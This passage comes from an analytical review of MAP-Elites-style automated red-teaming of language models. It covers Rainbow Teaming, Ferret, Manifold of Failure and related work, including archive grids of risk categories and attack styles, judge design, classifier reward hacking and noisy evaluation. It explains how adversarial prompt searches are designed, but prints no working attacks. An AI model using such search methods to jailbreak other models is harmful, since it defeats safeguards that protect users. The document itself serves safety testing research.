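To find out which parts of the method mattered, Samvelyan and colleagues ran two reduced versions against Llama 2-chat 7B.

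In No Stepping Stones, the mutator writes each candidate from scratch for the chosen risk category and then applies the attack style, as it does at the start of a normal run. The archive still keeps the best prompt in each cell but no longer supplies parents for new ones. This is close to the exhaustive search that Mouret and Clune imagined, with a language model repeatedly writing prompts directly for each cell. It ended with a lower ASR than Rainbow Teaming, so evolving prompts from parents still helped even though the mutator could target a chosen cell.

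The Same Cell Mutations baseline uses parents, but each offspring competes only for its parent's cell. The run therefore becomes 100 separate parallel searches, with no goal switching. This baseline also did worse than the full method, and the researchers conclude that mutations across categories are important.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison has a flaw. The full method draws parents uniformly and aims their offspring at weak cells. If offspring must stay in the parent's cell and parents are still drawn uniformly, the bias towards weak cells disappears along with the movement between cells. Some of the gap may therefore come from directing too few mutations at weak cells. The similarity filter could also add to the gap, because a rewrite that keeps both the subject and the style seems more likely to resemble its parent and be discarded. A fairer control would choose a weak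 cell and mutate its elite.

Neither baseline changes the number of prompts a cell can hold, so comparisons with them, like Mouret and Clune's experiments, don't show whether the limit of one per cell helps, hurts or makes no difference.

### Trivia questions

The team also used the method to find trivia questions that Llama 2-chat 7B gets wrong. The grid combined ten topics, four question words (who, what, when and where) and ten ranges of length between 24 and 96 characters. That makes 400 cells, although the list of settings gives an archive size of 100. The run started from 256 questions in a trivia dataset and lasted 1,000 iterations.

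Rainbow Teaming changes the test for trivia questions because answers to different questions are hard to compare. Both the target and an oracle, Llama 2-chat 70B, answer each candidate question. The judge then checks that the question is factual and that the oracle's answer is better than the target's. On one question about *Moby-Dick*, the oracle correctly named the ship as the Pequod, while the target answered "USS Enterprise". A question that passes both checks enters the archive with a fitness of 1, and one that fails can still enter an empty cell as a stepping stone, with a fitness of 0.1.

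Fitness therefore takes only two values, so it can't rank one success above another. As Samvelyan and colleagues describe the rule, each new success enters the archive and overwrites any earlier success in the same cell, which leaves the cell with its latest good question. Under the strict comparison in Mouret and Clune's pseudocode, the cell would keep its earliest success.

Rainbow Teaming beat a version that wrote every question from scratch:

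| | Rainbow Teaming | No Stepping Stones |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Coverage | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.50 | 0.60 |

If the mean covers only filled cells, the fitness scores imply that about 90% of the stored questions fooled the target, against 77% for the baseline. Building on earlier questions therefore helps, but writing each one from scratch achieves most of the same success rate. The baseline's empty cells were mainly those for short questions. This is probably because the mutator is told only to lengthen or shorten a question, so producing the shortest ones may take several rounds of trimming, and the baseline can't do this because it starts over each time.

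Coverage is informative here, unlike in the safety experiment. The mutator may produce a long question when the target is a short one, and long questions cannot fill the cells for short ones.

A third application, to cybersecurity, crossed ten cyberattack tactics with ten ranges of prompt length. After 200 iterations, an automated evaluator classified every prompt in the archives as successful for all four targets, while a human expert accepted between 80% and 94%.

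### What a run costs

Each iteration of the safety search makes two calls to the mutator, one to the target and four to the judge, so a run of 2,000 iterations makes 14,000 calls. Each call handles a batch of prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues give the usual batch size as 16 in their discussion of computing requirements and as 32 in their list of settings. With batches of 16, a run generates 32,000 candidates, or an average of 320 per cell, and the models write up to 224,000 texts in all. With batches of 32, these figures double. A typical run took about two days on a cluster where the team had between 128 and 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs.

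Rainbow Teaming does more evaluations per cell than Mouret and Clune's soft-robot runs and far fewer than Clune's map of robot gaits, but each of its evaluations takes much more computation than a short physics simulation.

More than half of the calls go to the judge. The team estimates that a model able to compare two responses reliably in one call would reduce the calls per iteration from seven to four. They also suggest collecting prompts from archives saved earlier in each run, which might enlarge the final dataset tenfold. Those archives contain prompts that were later replaced in their cells, and the team's recommendation suggests that many of them are still worth having.

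### The limits its designers saw

Samvelyan and colleagues name two limits that come from MAP-Elites. First, the features and their categories are fixed before the run, so the search cannot add a category for a weakness that nobody anticipated. They would like future versions to discover categories automatically. Second, the number of cells caps the output, so a grid of 100 cells yields at most 100 prompts, however long the run lasts.

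The Rainbow Teaming paper also acknowledges that the method is expensive and poorly suited to producing a prompt for one particular purpose, such as a fake news story about a named politician. It describes these limitations as partly an advantage, because they make the method less attractive to people who want to misuse it.

Samvelyan and colleagues suggest raising the cap by adding features or categories, or by storing several prompts in each cell. They note on their project page that extra features multiply the number of prompts. A third feature with ten values would turn 100 cells into 1,000, but it would also cut the average number of candidates per cell from 320 to 32 unless the budget grew. Two quite different role-play attacks about fraud would still compete for one cell if they had the same value for the new feature.

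Storing several prompts per cell would let both attacks survive without a new feature. It would complicate replacement, because a judge that compares responses in pairs would need a rule for which stored prompt a new one must beat. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* proposes the change again, this time to collect a wider range of strategies within each cell, but leaves it for future work. It also reports that Rainbow Teaming has been used in testing and strengthening the Llama 3 models since version 3.1.

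*T-MAP* (2026) extends the original arrangement, a grid of risk categories and attack styles, to AI agents. It searches for prompts that lead agents to cause harm through the tools they use, such as by carrying out a damaging series of actions. Each cell stores the single best prompt found so far and a record of what the agent did.

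## How cells are defined and prompts assigned to them

The grid's designer decides which prompts the search treats as different. Two prompts compete only if they belong to the same cell, however similar they are. Rainbow Teaming's safety grid has no axis for length, so a one-line attack and a page-long attack compete if they share a subject and a style. Its cybersecurity grid has a length axis, so it could keep both.

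A designer could define variety by wording instead, using a measure such as self-BLEU. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) replaces simpler measures of diversity with a grid of attack styles and risk categories, to match real security threats more closely. That seems sensible, since a developer cares more about whether two attacks concern fraud or weapons than about how many words they share. But the grid works only if the designer picks useful categories and the search puts each prompt in the right cell.

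### Choosing the cell first or measuring it afterwards

Samvelyan and colleagues chose the cell for each prompt before generating it, which avoided classifier errors. But the mutator can write a prompt that doesn't match its label.

The judge in Rainbow Teaming may favour prompts that stray from their cell's subject. It compares only the two responses and picks the more harmful one, whatever the subject. Suppose the cell for self-harm and slang holds a prompt that draws a mildly unsafe answer about self-harm. The mutator then produces a prompt meant for that cell but about illegal weapons, and the target gives a much more dangerous answer. The judge picks the second response, so a prompt about weapons now occupies the cell for self-harm. A later prompt about self-harm can replace it only if the judge picks the response it draws over the one about weapons.

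Llama Guard's narrower count included a prompt only if the response was harmful in the cell's own risk category. By that count, 95% of the prompts found for Llama 2-chat 7B succeeded, so drift between risk categories was probably uncommon. The check is imperfect, because one response can be harmful in several categories and Llama Guard's verdicts matched those of human annotators only 78% of the time. Samvelyan and colleagues report no similar check on attack styles, so a cell labelled "word play" may hold a prompt that uses no word play.

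Measuring the descriptor after a prompt is generated, as the original MAP-Elites does, avoids unchecked labels but depends on the classifier's accuracy. If a classifier is right 90% of the time on each of two axes, and its errors are independent, it puts 19% of prompts in the wrong cell (1 − 0.9²). A misplaced prompt can replace an elite that belonged in that cell. Measurement also doesn't steer the mutator towards subjects it rarely produces.

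Some descriptors need no classifier because a program can measure them from the prompt without error. *Diverse Prompts* (Santos, Julia and Nascimento, 2025) used three such descriptors in a MAP-Elites search for prompts that help small language models solve reasoning tasks: the number of worked examples in the prompt, its length in words, and the number of reasoning steps it asked for. In 21 of 28 runs, MAP-Elites found prompts with over 55% accuracy for more than 60% of the grid of examples and reasoning steps. Random sampling did so in 6 of 28.

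An exact descriptor can still miss the difference that matters. Santos and colleagues limited each model's answer to three tokens (words or pieces of words), which is too short to write out any reasoning. Their "reasoning depth" axis therefore recorded how many steps a prompt requested rather than how many the model wrote out. Attack length has a similar weakness in red-teaming, since it is easy to measure but two attacks of equal length may have nothing else in common.

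A search can also combine the two approaches by asking the mutator for a prompt in a particular cell and then measuring which cell the prompt falls in. A prompt that misses its intended cell can then compete in the cell it fits. Measuring adds at least one model call per prompt if a language model does it.

### Nearly the same prompt in several cells

Even with perfect labels, different cells can hold nearly the same prompt, because the categories overlap. A request for help stealing bank details through fake emails could count as criminal planning, fraud or hacking. If it is also a role play set in the past, it fits two attack styles, so the same text could fill six cells.

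Rainbow Teaming's similarity filter, which drops a candidate that shares too much wording with its parent, exists to prevent this. Samvelyan and colleagues measured its effect by running the search against Llama 2-chat 7B with and without it:

| | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, by GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| BERTScore | 0.74 | 0.83 |
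| Compression ratio | 3.10 | 6.35 |

The last four rows measure how similar the prompts in an archive are, and higher values mean less variety. ROUGE-L is based on long sequences of shared words, while BERTScore compares meaning more than exact wording. The compression ratio shows how far a standard program can shrink the text by removing repetition. Compression shrank the archive to about a third of its size with the filter and to less than a sixth without it.

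Without the filter, the search reuses highly effective prompts in many cells. This can help find a weakness that does not depend on the category, but an archive of 100 prompts then contains far fewer than 100 distinct attacks.

The archive without the filter scores better on the grid's own measures. Its ASR is higher, and copying a prompt into an empty cell raises coverage as much as writing a new one. The QD-score also fails to distinguish copies from new prompts, because it adds up the cells on the assumption that their contents differ. A study that reports only these measures could therefore present a set of near-copies as a diverse archive, so it should also report a measure of the text itself.

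### How many cells to use

With ten categories on each of K axes, a grid has 10 to the power K cells. A run of Rainbow Teaming with batches of 16 generates 32,000 candidates, which would spread over larger grids as follows:

| Axes | Cells | Candidates per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3,200 |
| 2 | 100 | 320 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 32 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.32 |

With five axes, at least 68% of the cells would stay empty even if every candidate landed in a different one. With four, most cells would receive only a few candidates, and their elites would be little better than first drafts. With only one axis, such as risk category, two attacks about fraud would compete for the same cell even if one used role-play and the other used misspellings. The search would discard one of them, although they exploit different weaknesses.

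*Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive* (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2016) proposes a way to add axes without adding cells. The user chooses the number of cells, k, and the algorithm spreads k points through the space of descriptors. Each point's cell is the region closer to it than to any other point. This division is a Voronoi tessellation. It is centroidal when every point lies at the centre of its own region, which keeps the regions well spread.

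To find the points, the algorithm starts with k random ones and scatters a much larger number of samples through the space. It assigns each sample to the nearest point, moves each point to the average position of its samples, and repeats. Suppose there is one descriptor, from 0 to 1, and two points that start at 0.1 and 0.3. The boundary between their regions is at 0.2, so the points move to the middles of those regions, 0.1 and 0.6. The boundary is now at 0.35, so the points move to 0.175 and 0.675. They eventually settle at 0.25 and 0.75, which divides the range in half. MAP-Elites then runs as usual, except that it assigns each solution to the cell of the nearest point.

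Vassiliades and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot in a maze, using positions along the robot's path as descriptors. Each run had 200,000 evaluations.

| Numbers in the descriptor | Cells in ordinary grid | Share filled | Voronoi cells | Share filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,041 | 72% | 5,000 | 73% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 9% | 5,000 | 46% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.5% | 5,000 | 40% |

The Voronoi version of MAP-Elites still filled 36% of its cells when the descriptor had 1,000 numbers. An ordinary grid would have needed 4,096 terabytes of memory for a descriptor with only 50 numbers.

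Comparing the shares of cells filled makes the ordinary grid look worse than it was. It filled half a percent of a million cells, which is about 5,200 solutions, while the other version filled 40% of 5,000 cells, which is 2,000. In the maze, both versions also found about equally good solutions.

A second experiment, on a six-legged walking robot, gives better evidence for the method. With 6 numbers in the descriptor, both versions reached a top speed of 0.47 m/s. With 24, the ordinary grid reached only 0.16 m/s and the Voronoi version 0.44 m/s. Vassiliades and colleagues attribute the difference to weak selection pressure in the grid. When the archive holds a million elites, most have replaced few or no other solutions, so a randomly drawn parent is likely to be poor.

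They also varied the number of Voronoi cells for the walking robot. Top speed was about the same with anything from 10 to 10,000 cells but fell at 100,000. When they removed one of the robot's legs and searched the archive for a gait that still worked, 10,000 cells gave the best results and 10 the worst. An archive with very few cells can contain an excellent solution to the original problem and nothing useful for a slightly different one. Developers face a similar problem, because the attacks a model will face after release may differ from those that worked best in testing.

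Voronoi cells suit numerical descriptors because they need a distance between any two descriptors, and there is no obvious distance between categories such as self-harm and fraud. The method also divides the space before the search begins, so the user must know roughly which descriptors are possible. For the maze, the researchers had to generate sample paths that a robot could follow, since random points would have put many cells in places no path could reach. In red-teaming, a fixed number of cells would help most where a language model rates prompts on many numerical scales.

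### Manifold of Failure: 625 cells

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) rates prompts on two scales from 0 to 1. Query indirection runs from a plain request to a highly metaphorical or hypothetical one. Authority framing runs from no claim of authority to a strong claim to be an administrator or expert. Dividing each scale into 25 ranges gives 625 cells. The grid has no axis for type of harm. Two judge models score the response in ten harm categories, and the highest score becomes the fitness, so an attack about malware and one about self-harm compete for the same cell if they fall in the same range on both scales.

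Each run starts with 100 prompts and makes 15,000 queries to the target, or 24 per cell. Half of the mutations are meant to shift a prompt along one of the scales. OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini then rates each new prompt, and the rating determines which cell the prompt goes in. GPT-5-Mini also writes the mutations, so its ratings are not an independent check on them. If it is wrong about what counts as a strong claim of authority when it writes a mutation, it will probably make the same mistake when it rates the result.

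The targets were Meta's Llama-3-8B, from 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5-Mini, from 2025. Munshi and colleagues gave MAP-Elites and four baselines the same number of queries. The baselines were random prompting, GCG, PAIR and TAP. GCG adds an optimised string of characters to a request and, in its usual form, needs access to the model's internals. PAIR refines attacks, and TAP does so along several branches, dropping the weak ones. The table gives coverage, followed by the number of cells with a fitness above 0.5, the threshold for a vulnerability.

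| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 63.04%, 370 cells | 36.32%, 146 cells | 72.32%, 0 cells |
| PAIR | 61.44%, 291 cells | 63.20%, 73 cells | 58.56%, 0 cells |
| TAP | 41.76%, 255 cells | 25.60%, 68 cells | 30.08%, 0 cells |
| GCG | 7.20%, 173 cells | 34.72%, 0 cells | no result |
| Random | 5.28%, 30 cells | 0.80%, 3 cells | 9.01%, 0 cells |

One entry for GCG on Llama-3-8B must be wrong, because GCG cannot have found vulnerabilities in 173 cells if it filled only 45 (7.20% of 625). There are also two smaller errors. The abstract gives 63% as the highest coverage, but GPT-5-Mini's is 72%. The text calls GPT-5-Mini's QD-score the lowest of the three, but at 213.2 it is well above GPT-OSS-20B's 165.8.

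MAP-Elites found the largest number of vulnerable cells on both models that had any, but its coverage was less impressive. It filled only ten more cells than PAIR on Llama-3-8B and far fewer on GPT-OSS-20B, even though PAIR doesn't try to cover the grid. Munshi and colleagues suggest that much of GPT-OSS-20B's space resists their mutations. But PAIR filled at least 168 cells there that MAP-Elites had left empty, so those cells could be reached.

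Coverage also varies a lot between targets, which is odd because both descriptors describe the prompt, and a prompt can be just as indirect or authoritative whichever model receives it. The difference may come partly from a rule that a prompt can fill an empty cell only if its fitness is at least 0.05, which makes coverage depend on the target's responses as well as the range of prompts. GPT-5-Mini's responses averaged 0.47 across the filled cells, so its prompts rarely fell below the threshold. A model that gave clean refusals scoring close to zero would leave cells empty, and its coverage would be low however widely the search had looked.

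The ratings could also leave some cells empty, because a language model may well give round numbers more often than others. If GPT-5-Mini rated prompts only in steps of 0.05, it could give just 21 different ratings on each scale. Four of the 25 ranges would then never receive a prompt, and at most 441 cells, or 71% of the grid, could be filled. It must sometimes have given finer ratings, because MAP-Elites filled 452 cells in one run, but rounding could explain some of the gaps. The ranges are also narrow enough that small inconsistencies in the ratings can change a prompt's cell. If two near-copies of a prompt are rated 0.43 and 0.45, they land in different cells, and both count towards coverage. Munshi and colleagues report no comparison between these ratings and human ones.

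They also tested five other models with 3,000 queries each, about five per cell. Average coverage over three runs ranged from 18.6% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 27.9% for Mistral Large 3. Using fewer queries probably accounts for much of the drop. For some models, coverage also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8 percentage points for Mistral Large 3.

### Quality-Diversity Evolution: 216 cells, 36 filled

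Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, avoids the labelling problem by building prompts from parts. Each solution is a short list of choices, including a strategy (such as role play or a hypothetical scenario) and an encoding that disguises the text. A program uses templates to turn the list into a prompt. The list already records the strategy and encoding, so only the length has to be measured. Six strategies, six encodings and six length ranges make 216 cells.

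The experiments were run in January 2026 but used older models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Devstral-small-2, a small coding model without dedicated safety training. A run had 30 generations of 30 prompts, which made 900 evaluations, or about four per cell, except on Devstral, which had 20 generations. A simple program scored each response by looking for phrases typical of refusals, and misjudged about 12% of a sample of 50. The best fitness was 1.0 on Devstral, 0.8 on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, and 0.4 on Claude, which is the score for an ambiguous response. All the prompts made the same generic request for something harmful, so the scores don't measure which kinds of harm a model would help with.

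The search filled 36 of the 216 cells, or 16.7%. There are also exactly 36 combinations of strategy and encoding, so each combination may have produced prompts in only one length range. If so, the third axis, length, multiplied the number of cells by six without adding any variety, and no search could have filled more than a sixth of the grid. This is plausible because the request never changed and the templates and encoding largely determine a prompt's length. Mitra gives no results by length, and Mitra's conference poster maps the archive by strategy and encoding alone.

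The share of cells held by each strategy, however, suggests that length did vary. With one filled cell for every combination of strategy and encoding, each strategy would hold 6 of the 36 cells, or 17%. Mitra reports that hypothetical scenarios held 31% of the occupied cells and role play only 8%. If every model's archive had 36 filled cells, hypothetical scenarios would average 11 cells per archive, which is more than six encodings can supply unless length varies. But these percentages pool all four models, and 36 may be the number of cells filled for at least one of them. The individual archives could then be smaller and uneven even if length did not vary. A count of filled cells for each range of length would settle the question, which the published numbers leave open.

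Mitra contrasts this design with Rainbow Teaming, but wrongly describes the latter as evolving prompts "over a learned embedding space", where a model represents texts as lists of numbers. Samvelyan and colleagues describe a grid of categories written by hand, and their similarity filter compares words. In the poster, Mitra says only that Rainbow Teaming evolves the text of prompts directly, which is correct.

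A follow-up, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026), replaced length with type of harm. The new grid has 6 × 6 × 8 = 288 cells, but the starting prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful behaviours in only seven categories. At least 36 cells must therefore stay empty, and coverage cannot exceed 87.5%. Each run made about 10,000 evaluations, yet one run ended without any prompts in one of the seven categories. Samvelyan and colleagues chose cells in advance to prevent this kind of neglect.

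### Failures outside the categories

The most serious objection to all these grids is that the designer has to choose the categories before seeing the failures. A grid of risk categories and attack styles has no cell for the tendency to go along with dubious premises, which Perez and colleagues found in their chatbot. A prompt that exploited this tendency could still enter the archive under another label, but it would survive only by scoring higher than the ordinary attacks in that cell. A full grid can therefore give false reassurance, because it shows only that the search has covered the categories the designer listed.

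Anthropic's abstractive red-teaming method searches over the categories themselves. Each category is a description in plain language, such as queries in Chinese about family roles. The method generates many queries that fit the description and scores the target model's responses. Other methods form groups during the search. Both approaches can find patterns that nobody listed beforehand.

The argument for fixed categories is that people can read the result. On the web page *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, Mouret explains that users can look at a finished archive to see how each feature affects performance, for example that one feature makes no difference or that another has to stay below some threshold. On a logical deduction task, Santos and colleagues found that only prompts without worked examples did well for any of the four models they tested. This was visible on the map because the number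 of examples was one of its axes. In red-teaming, a developer who sees a row of successful attacks under "fraud" knows which training data to improve. If a group emerges during the search instead, someone may need to work out what its members have in common.

Readable labels help only if they are accurate, and nobody has shown that Rainbow Teaming's attack-style labels are. The archive holds only 100 prompts, so a person could check the labels by reading them all.

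## How a new prompt replaces the old one

When a new prompt falls in an occupied cell, a single-elite archive keeps one prompt and deletes the other. A mistake can do lasting harm because the deleted prompt can never become a parent, while the kept prompt continues to produce offspring and is the one later prompts must beat. A typical run of Rainbow Teaming makes more than 20,000 of these decisions, each based on one response to each prompt.

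There are two common ways to decide whether a new prompt replaces the old one. A score-based rule keeps the prompt whose response scores higher. A pairwise rule keeps the prompt whose response a judge finds more harmful when comparing the two. Samvelyan and colleagues chose the pairwise rule because earlier research had found that language models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one. They also chose it because any score on a fixed scale has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, a better prompt cannot score higher.

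### Replacing the judge with a score

The researchers tested the judge by running the search against Llama 2-chat 7B with and without it. Without the judge, a candidate replaced the elite if Llama Guard gave its response a higher probability of being unsafe. This score-based version had a higher attack success rate than the version with the judge when measured by Llama Guard, but a lower one when measured by GPT-4. The researchers also thought its prompts were worse. It replaced few prompts once Llama Guard's scores had reached their cap of 1.0, while the version with the judge kept replacing them. Both versions started from human-written attacks and used slightly different mutator instructions from the main experiments, so their success rates are not comparable with the main results.

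The split between the two classifiers suggests reward hacking, in which a search raises its score without improving what the score should measure. Llama Guard makes mistakes, and a search that tries thousands of prompts and keeps the highest scorers will collect prompts whose responses Llama Guard overrates. GPT-4's verdicts could reveal the problem because neither version of the search used them to select prompts.

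Saturation is a separate fault and can occur even if the classifier is always right. Suppose one response vaguely encourages a fraud and another gives a complete plan for it. Llama Guard may give both 1.0, because its score measures confidence that a response is unsafe rather than how much harm it could do. The search then keeps whichever prompt came first. The two faults can also combine: if Llama Guard wrongly gives a harmless response 1.0, no later prompt can replace the one that produced it.

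Samvelyan and colleagues take the continuing updates as a sign that the judge kept improving the archive. By themselves, the updates are weak evidence of this, because the judge has to say which of two responses is more harmful and cannot call a tie. If the responses are equally harmful and each of the judge's four votes is a coin flip, the candidate gets three or four votes, and replaces an equally good elite, 31% of the time (5/16). The higher attack success rate measured by GPT-4 is better evidence that the judge's choices improved the archive.

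### The drawbacks of comparing pairs

Rainbow Teaming calls the judge four times to compare the two responses, twice in each order, so a judge that always picked the first response would split its votes two to two. The pseudocode replaces the elite only if the judge finds the new response more harmful, so the elite presumably survives a tie. Swapping the order keeps this bias from deciding the result, but four calls to such a judge give no information about which response is more harmful.

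The number of calls grows with the number of candidates. Finding the most harmful response among five new ones and the elite's takes five knockout comparisons, or 20 calls at four per comparison. A score-based rule needs only five calls, one for each new response, because the elite's score is already stored.

Pairwise verdicts also don't score prompts on a common scale, so they can't show which of 100 cells is weakest. Rainbow Teaming therefore has to run Llama Guard as well to choose which cell to target. The verdicts may be inconsistent too, with prompt A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. A cell could then cycle through the same three prompts without improving, which can't happen with fixed scores.

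Comparing responses in pairs does not protect a judge from manipulation. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested attacks meant to distort judges' verdicts and found that they worked on both individual scoring and pairwise comparison. A judge's resistance depended heavily on its instructions and the model used. In Rainbow Teaming, the judge sees only the target's responses, so the mutator can influence it only indirectly, but the search still favours responses that the judge overrates.

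### Ferret: several candidates and a trained score

Pala, Toh and colleagues (2025) returned to scoring in *FERRET* and tried to improve the score. Their system, Ferret, keeps one prompt per cell in a grid of 11 risk categories and ten attack styles. In each iteration, the mutator writes five candidates for the chosen cell instead of one. Ferret removes those that are too similar to the parent and collects the target's responses to the rest. It then discards candidates that Llama Guard 2 places in the wrong risk category, ranks the remaining ones, and compares the best one with the current elite.

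Ferret chooses cells with weights proportional to exp((1 − z)/T), where z is the cell's fitness and T is the temperature. This form avoids the sign error in Rainbow Teaming's printed formula.

Pala and colleagues compared four ways of ranking candidates. One uses Llama Guard 2's probability that the response is unsafe. Another uses Mistral 7B as a pairwise judge, first to remove candidates that lose to the elite and then to run a knockout among the rest. A third uses the judge for the first step and Llama Guard 2 for the second.

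The last method uses a reward model, which is trained on preferences to output a score. To train it, the researchers ran the search with five mutations per iteration and had Mistral and Llama Guard sort the candidates and the elite by harmfulness. Each pair of neighbours in the sorted list became a training example, 24,000 in total. The reward model puts the results of many comparisons on one scale, but it is trained on the same two models' judgments and probably inherits some of their mistakes.

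The targets were Llama 2-chat 7B (2023) and Llama 3-Instruct 8B (2024). Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate as judged by Llama Guard 2, then by GPT-4. As in Rainbow Teaming's own tests, only the Llama Guard 2 score requires the harm to match the prompt's category.

| | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 49%, 92% | 60%, 90% |
| Rainbow Teaming with category filter | 89%, 81% | 92%, 80% |
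| Ferret, Llama Guard 2 score | 100%, 78% | 100%, 76% |
| Ferret, pairwise judge | 97%, 75% | 99%, 89% |
| Ferret, judge and Llama Guard 2 | 94%, 91% | 95%, 80% |
| Ferret, reward model | 95%, 95% | 94%, 89% |

The abstract reports a 95% success rate for Ferret and a 46% improvement over Rainbow Teaming. That improvement is 46 percentage points, from 49% to 95%, and 40 of them come from adding the category filter to Rainbow Teaming. Some of that gain comes from how success is measured, because Llama Guard 2 both filters the candidates and counts the successes. When GPT-4 counts the successes, Ferret with the reward model scores three points higher than plain Rainbow Teaming on one target and one point lower on the other, where each point is about one prompt in an archive of 110.

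The filter did fix a problem. In the plain Rainbow Teaming archive for Llama 2-chat 7B, GPT-4 judged nine of the ten prompts in the violent-crimes row successful, but Llama Guard 2 judged none successful. Most of those prompts had probably drifted to other subjects, even though the judge's instructions named the cell's category. Pala and colleagues partly blame their mutator, which had 7 billion parameters, while the original had 70 billion. They could not reproduce the original results exactly.

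The version that ranked candidates by Llama Guard 2's score shows the same pattern as the earlier ablation. It got a perfect result from the classifier it optimised and a much lower one from GPT-4. Pala and colleagues suggest that it overfitted to Llama Guard 2. The comparison with the pairwise judge supports this on Llama 3-Instruct 8B, but on Llama 2-chat 7B the judge did slightly worse than the score by GPT-4's count, so the score can't be the only cause. The researchers also took each GPT-4 figure from the iteration with the highest Llama Guard 2 ASR, which may favour archives that suit Llama Guard 2.

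Different definitions of harm may also account for some of the gap. In the risk category of specialised financial, medical or legal advice, Llama Guard 2 accepted every prompt from the score-based version, while GPT-4 accepted three of ten for one target and two of ten for the other. GPT-4 may classify such advice as harmless.

Ferret's speed is easier to assess, because Pala and colleagues compared it with Rainbow Teaming plus the filter. With Llama Guard 2 as the judge, Ferret with the reward model reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 75% in 112 minutes, about 45% less time than the baseline's 202. It reached 90% in 299 minutes, 15% less than the baseline's 352. The target was presumably Llama 3-Instruct 8B, because the filtered baseline never reached 90% on Llama 2-chat 7B. When GPT-4 judged the attacks, the time saved shrank from 58% at an ASR of 65% to about 5% at 80%. These times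 cover only the search, not collecting the 24,000 pairs or training the reward model.

The number of mutations had a similar effect. Using three, four or five per iteration raised the ASR faster at first than using one or two, but all three settings levelled off at about 94%. The size of the reward model mattered more for the final result. The ASR peaked at 84% with the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and at 95% with the largest (8 billion).

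RainbowPlus also scores responses instead of comparing them. *RedTWIZ* (2025) adapts Ferret's archive to whole conversations and gives each conversation a fitness from 0 to 1, based mainly on how well it gets the target to write malicious code.

### Lucky elites

Both kinds of rule can go wrong because a language model's output is usually partly random. The same prompt may get a refusal the first time and a harmful answer the second. Testing each prompt only once doesn't show whether an attack works reliably or succeeded by chance.

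Suppose 20 candidate prompts reach a cell, each is tested once, and each has a 20% chance of drawing a harmful response. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. At least one succeeds about 99% of the time, so the cell looks solved even though its elite works only 20% of the time.

A stricter rule could require three successes in three tests. A candidate passes with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 1 − 0.992²⁰, or about 15%. If the search stops testing a candidate at its first failure, each candidate needs an average of only 1.24 tests, because 20% get a second test and 4% a third.

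A Rainbow Teaming run with batches of 16 produces an average of 320 candidates per cell. If each worked 20% of the time, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would succeed in three tests out of three. Requiring five successes in a row would cut that chance to about 10%, but would also reject two thirds of the prompts that work 80% of the time. A longer search therefore needs a stricter test, which rejects more good prompts.

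Rainbow Teaming makes the problem worse by reusing old responses. Its pseudocode stores the response to each elite beside the prompt and retrieves it when a challenger arrives. The reported number of model calls is consistent with this, since each iteration calls the target only once, for the new candidates. A prompt that once drew an extremely harmful response is therefore still judged on that response, even if the target would usually refuse. A challenger that works nine times in ten will lose to it if the challenger's one response is slightly milder.

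The published results don't show how often this happened. Samvelyan and colleagues retested finished archives on the models they were built to attack, and 90% to 96% of the prompts still worked, according to Llama Guard. But each prompt had four chances, so 95% would pass even if each worked only 53% of the time. The archives could therefore still contain many unreliable elites.

Judge errors are another source of luck. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, and 20 candidate prompts each draw a harmless response, there is a 64% chance that the judge flags at least one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines this problem in evaluations that count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its samples. Multiplying each method's attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful, lowered the rate considerably for several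 methods. In one comparison, the attack with the highest uncorrected rate had the lowest corrected rate. Repeated testing helps less with these errors, because a judge that misclassifies one response will probably misclassify similar ones.

### Adaptive sampling

Roboticists met this problem earlier, because a robot with the same controller may walk well in one trial and fall in the next. The simple remedy is to test every solution a fixed number of times and take the average, but this wastes tests on solutions that are clearly bad. *MAP-Elites for Noisy Domains by Adaptive Sampling* (Justesen, Risi and Mouret, 2019) instead makes the number of tests depend on the competition for a cell.

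One algorithm tests a challenger once and compares its average with the elite's. If the challenger's average is lower, the algorithm discards it and tests the elite once more. Otherwise it keeps testing the challenger until the challenger falls behind or has had as many tests as the elite. A challenger that is still ahead at that point takes the cell. Bad challengers therefore use few tests, and an elite gains a more accurate average each time it wins.

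Applied to prompts, this would soon lower the score of an elite that got lucky. Suppose an elite that works 20% of the time succeeded in its only test, so its average is 100%. Ten challengers then fail, and each failure triggers another test of the elite. After 11 tests, the elite will have about three successes, and a reliable prompt can easily beat its new average of about 27%.

Noise can also affect the descriptor, so repeated tests may show that an elite belongs in another cell. The algorithm then moves it, which could leave its old cell empty. To prevent this, Justesen and colleagues stored the ten best solutions in each cell. Only the best counted as the elite and served as a parent, while the others were kept as substitutes. Storing ten solutions worked better than storing one, but storing 100 brought no further improvement.

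Justesen and colleagues compared adaptive sampling with averaging a fixed number of tests (1, 10 or 100). On a mathematical test function with noisy fitness and exact descriptors, adaptive sampling gave the best total quality. On a simulated two-legged walker, averaging ten tests did best and adaptive sampling came second. They ran the first experiment three times but the walker only once, so the ranking on the walker may be due to chance.

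### Deep grids
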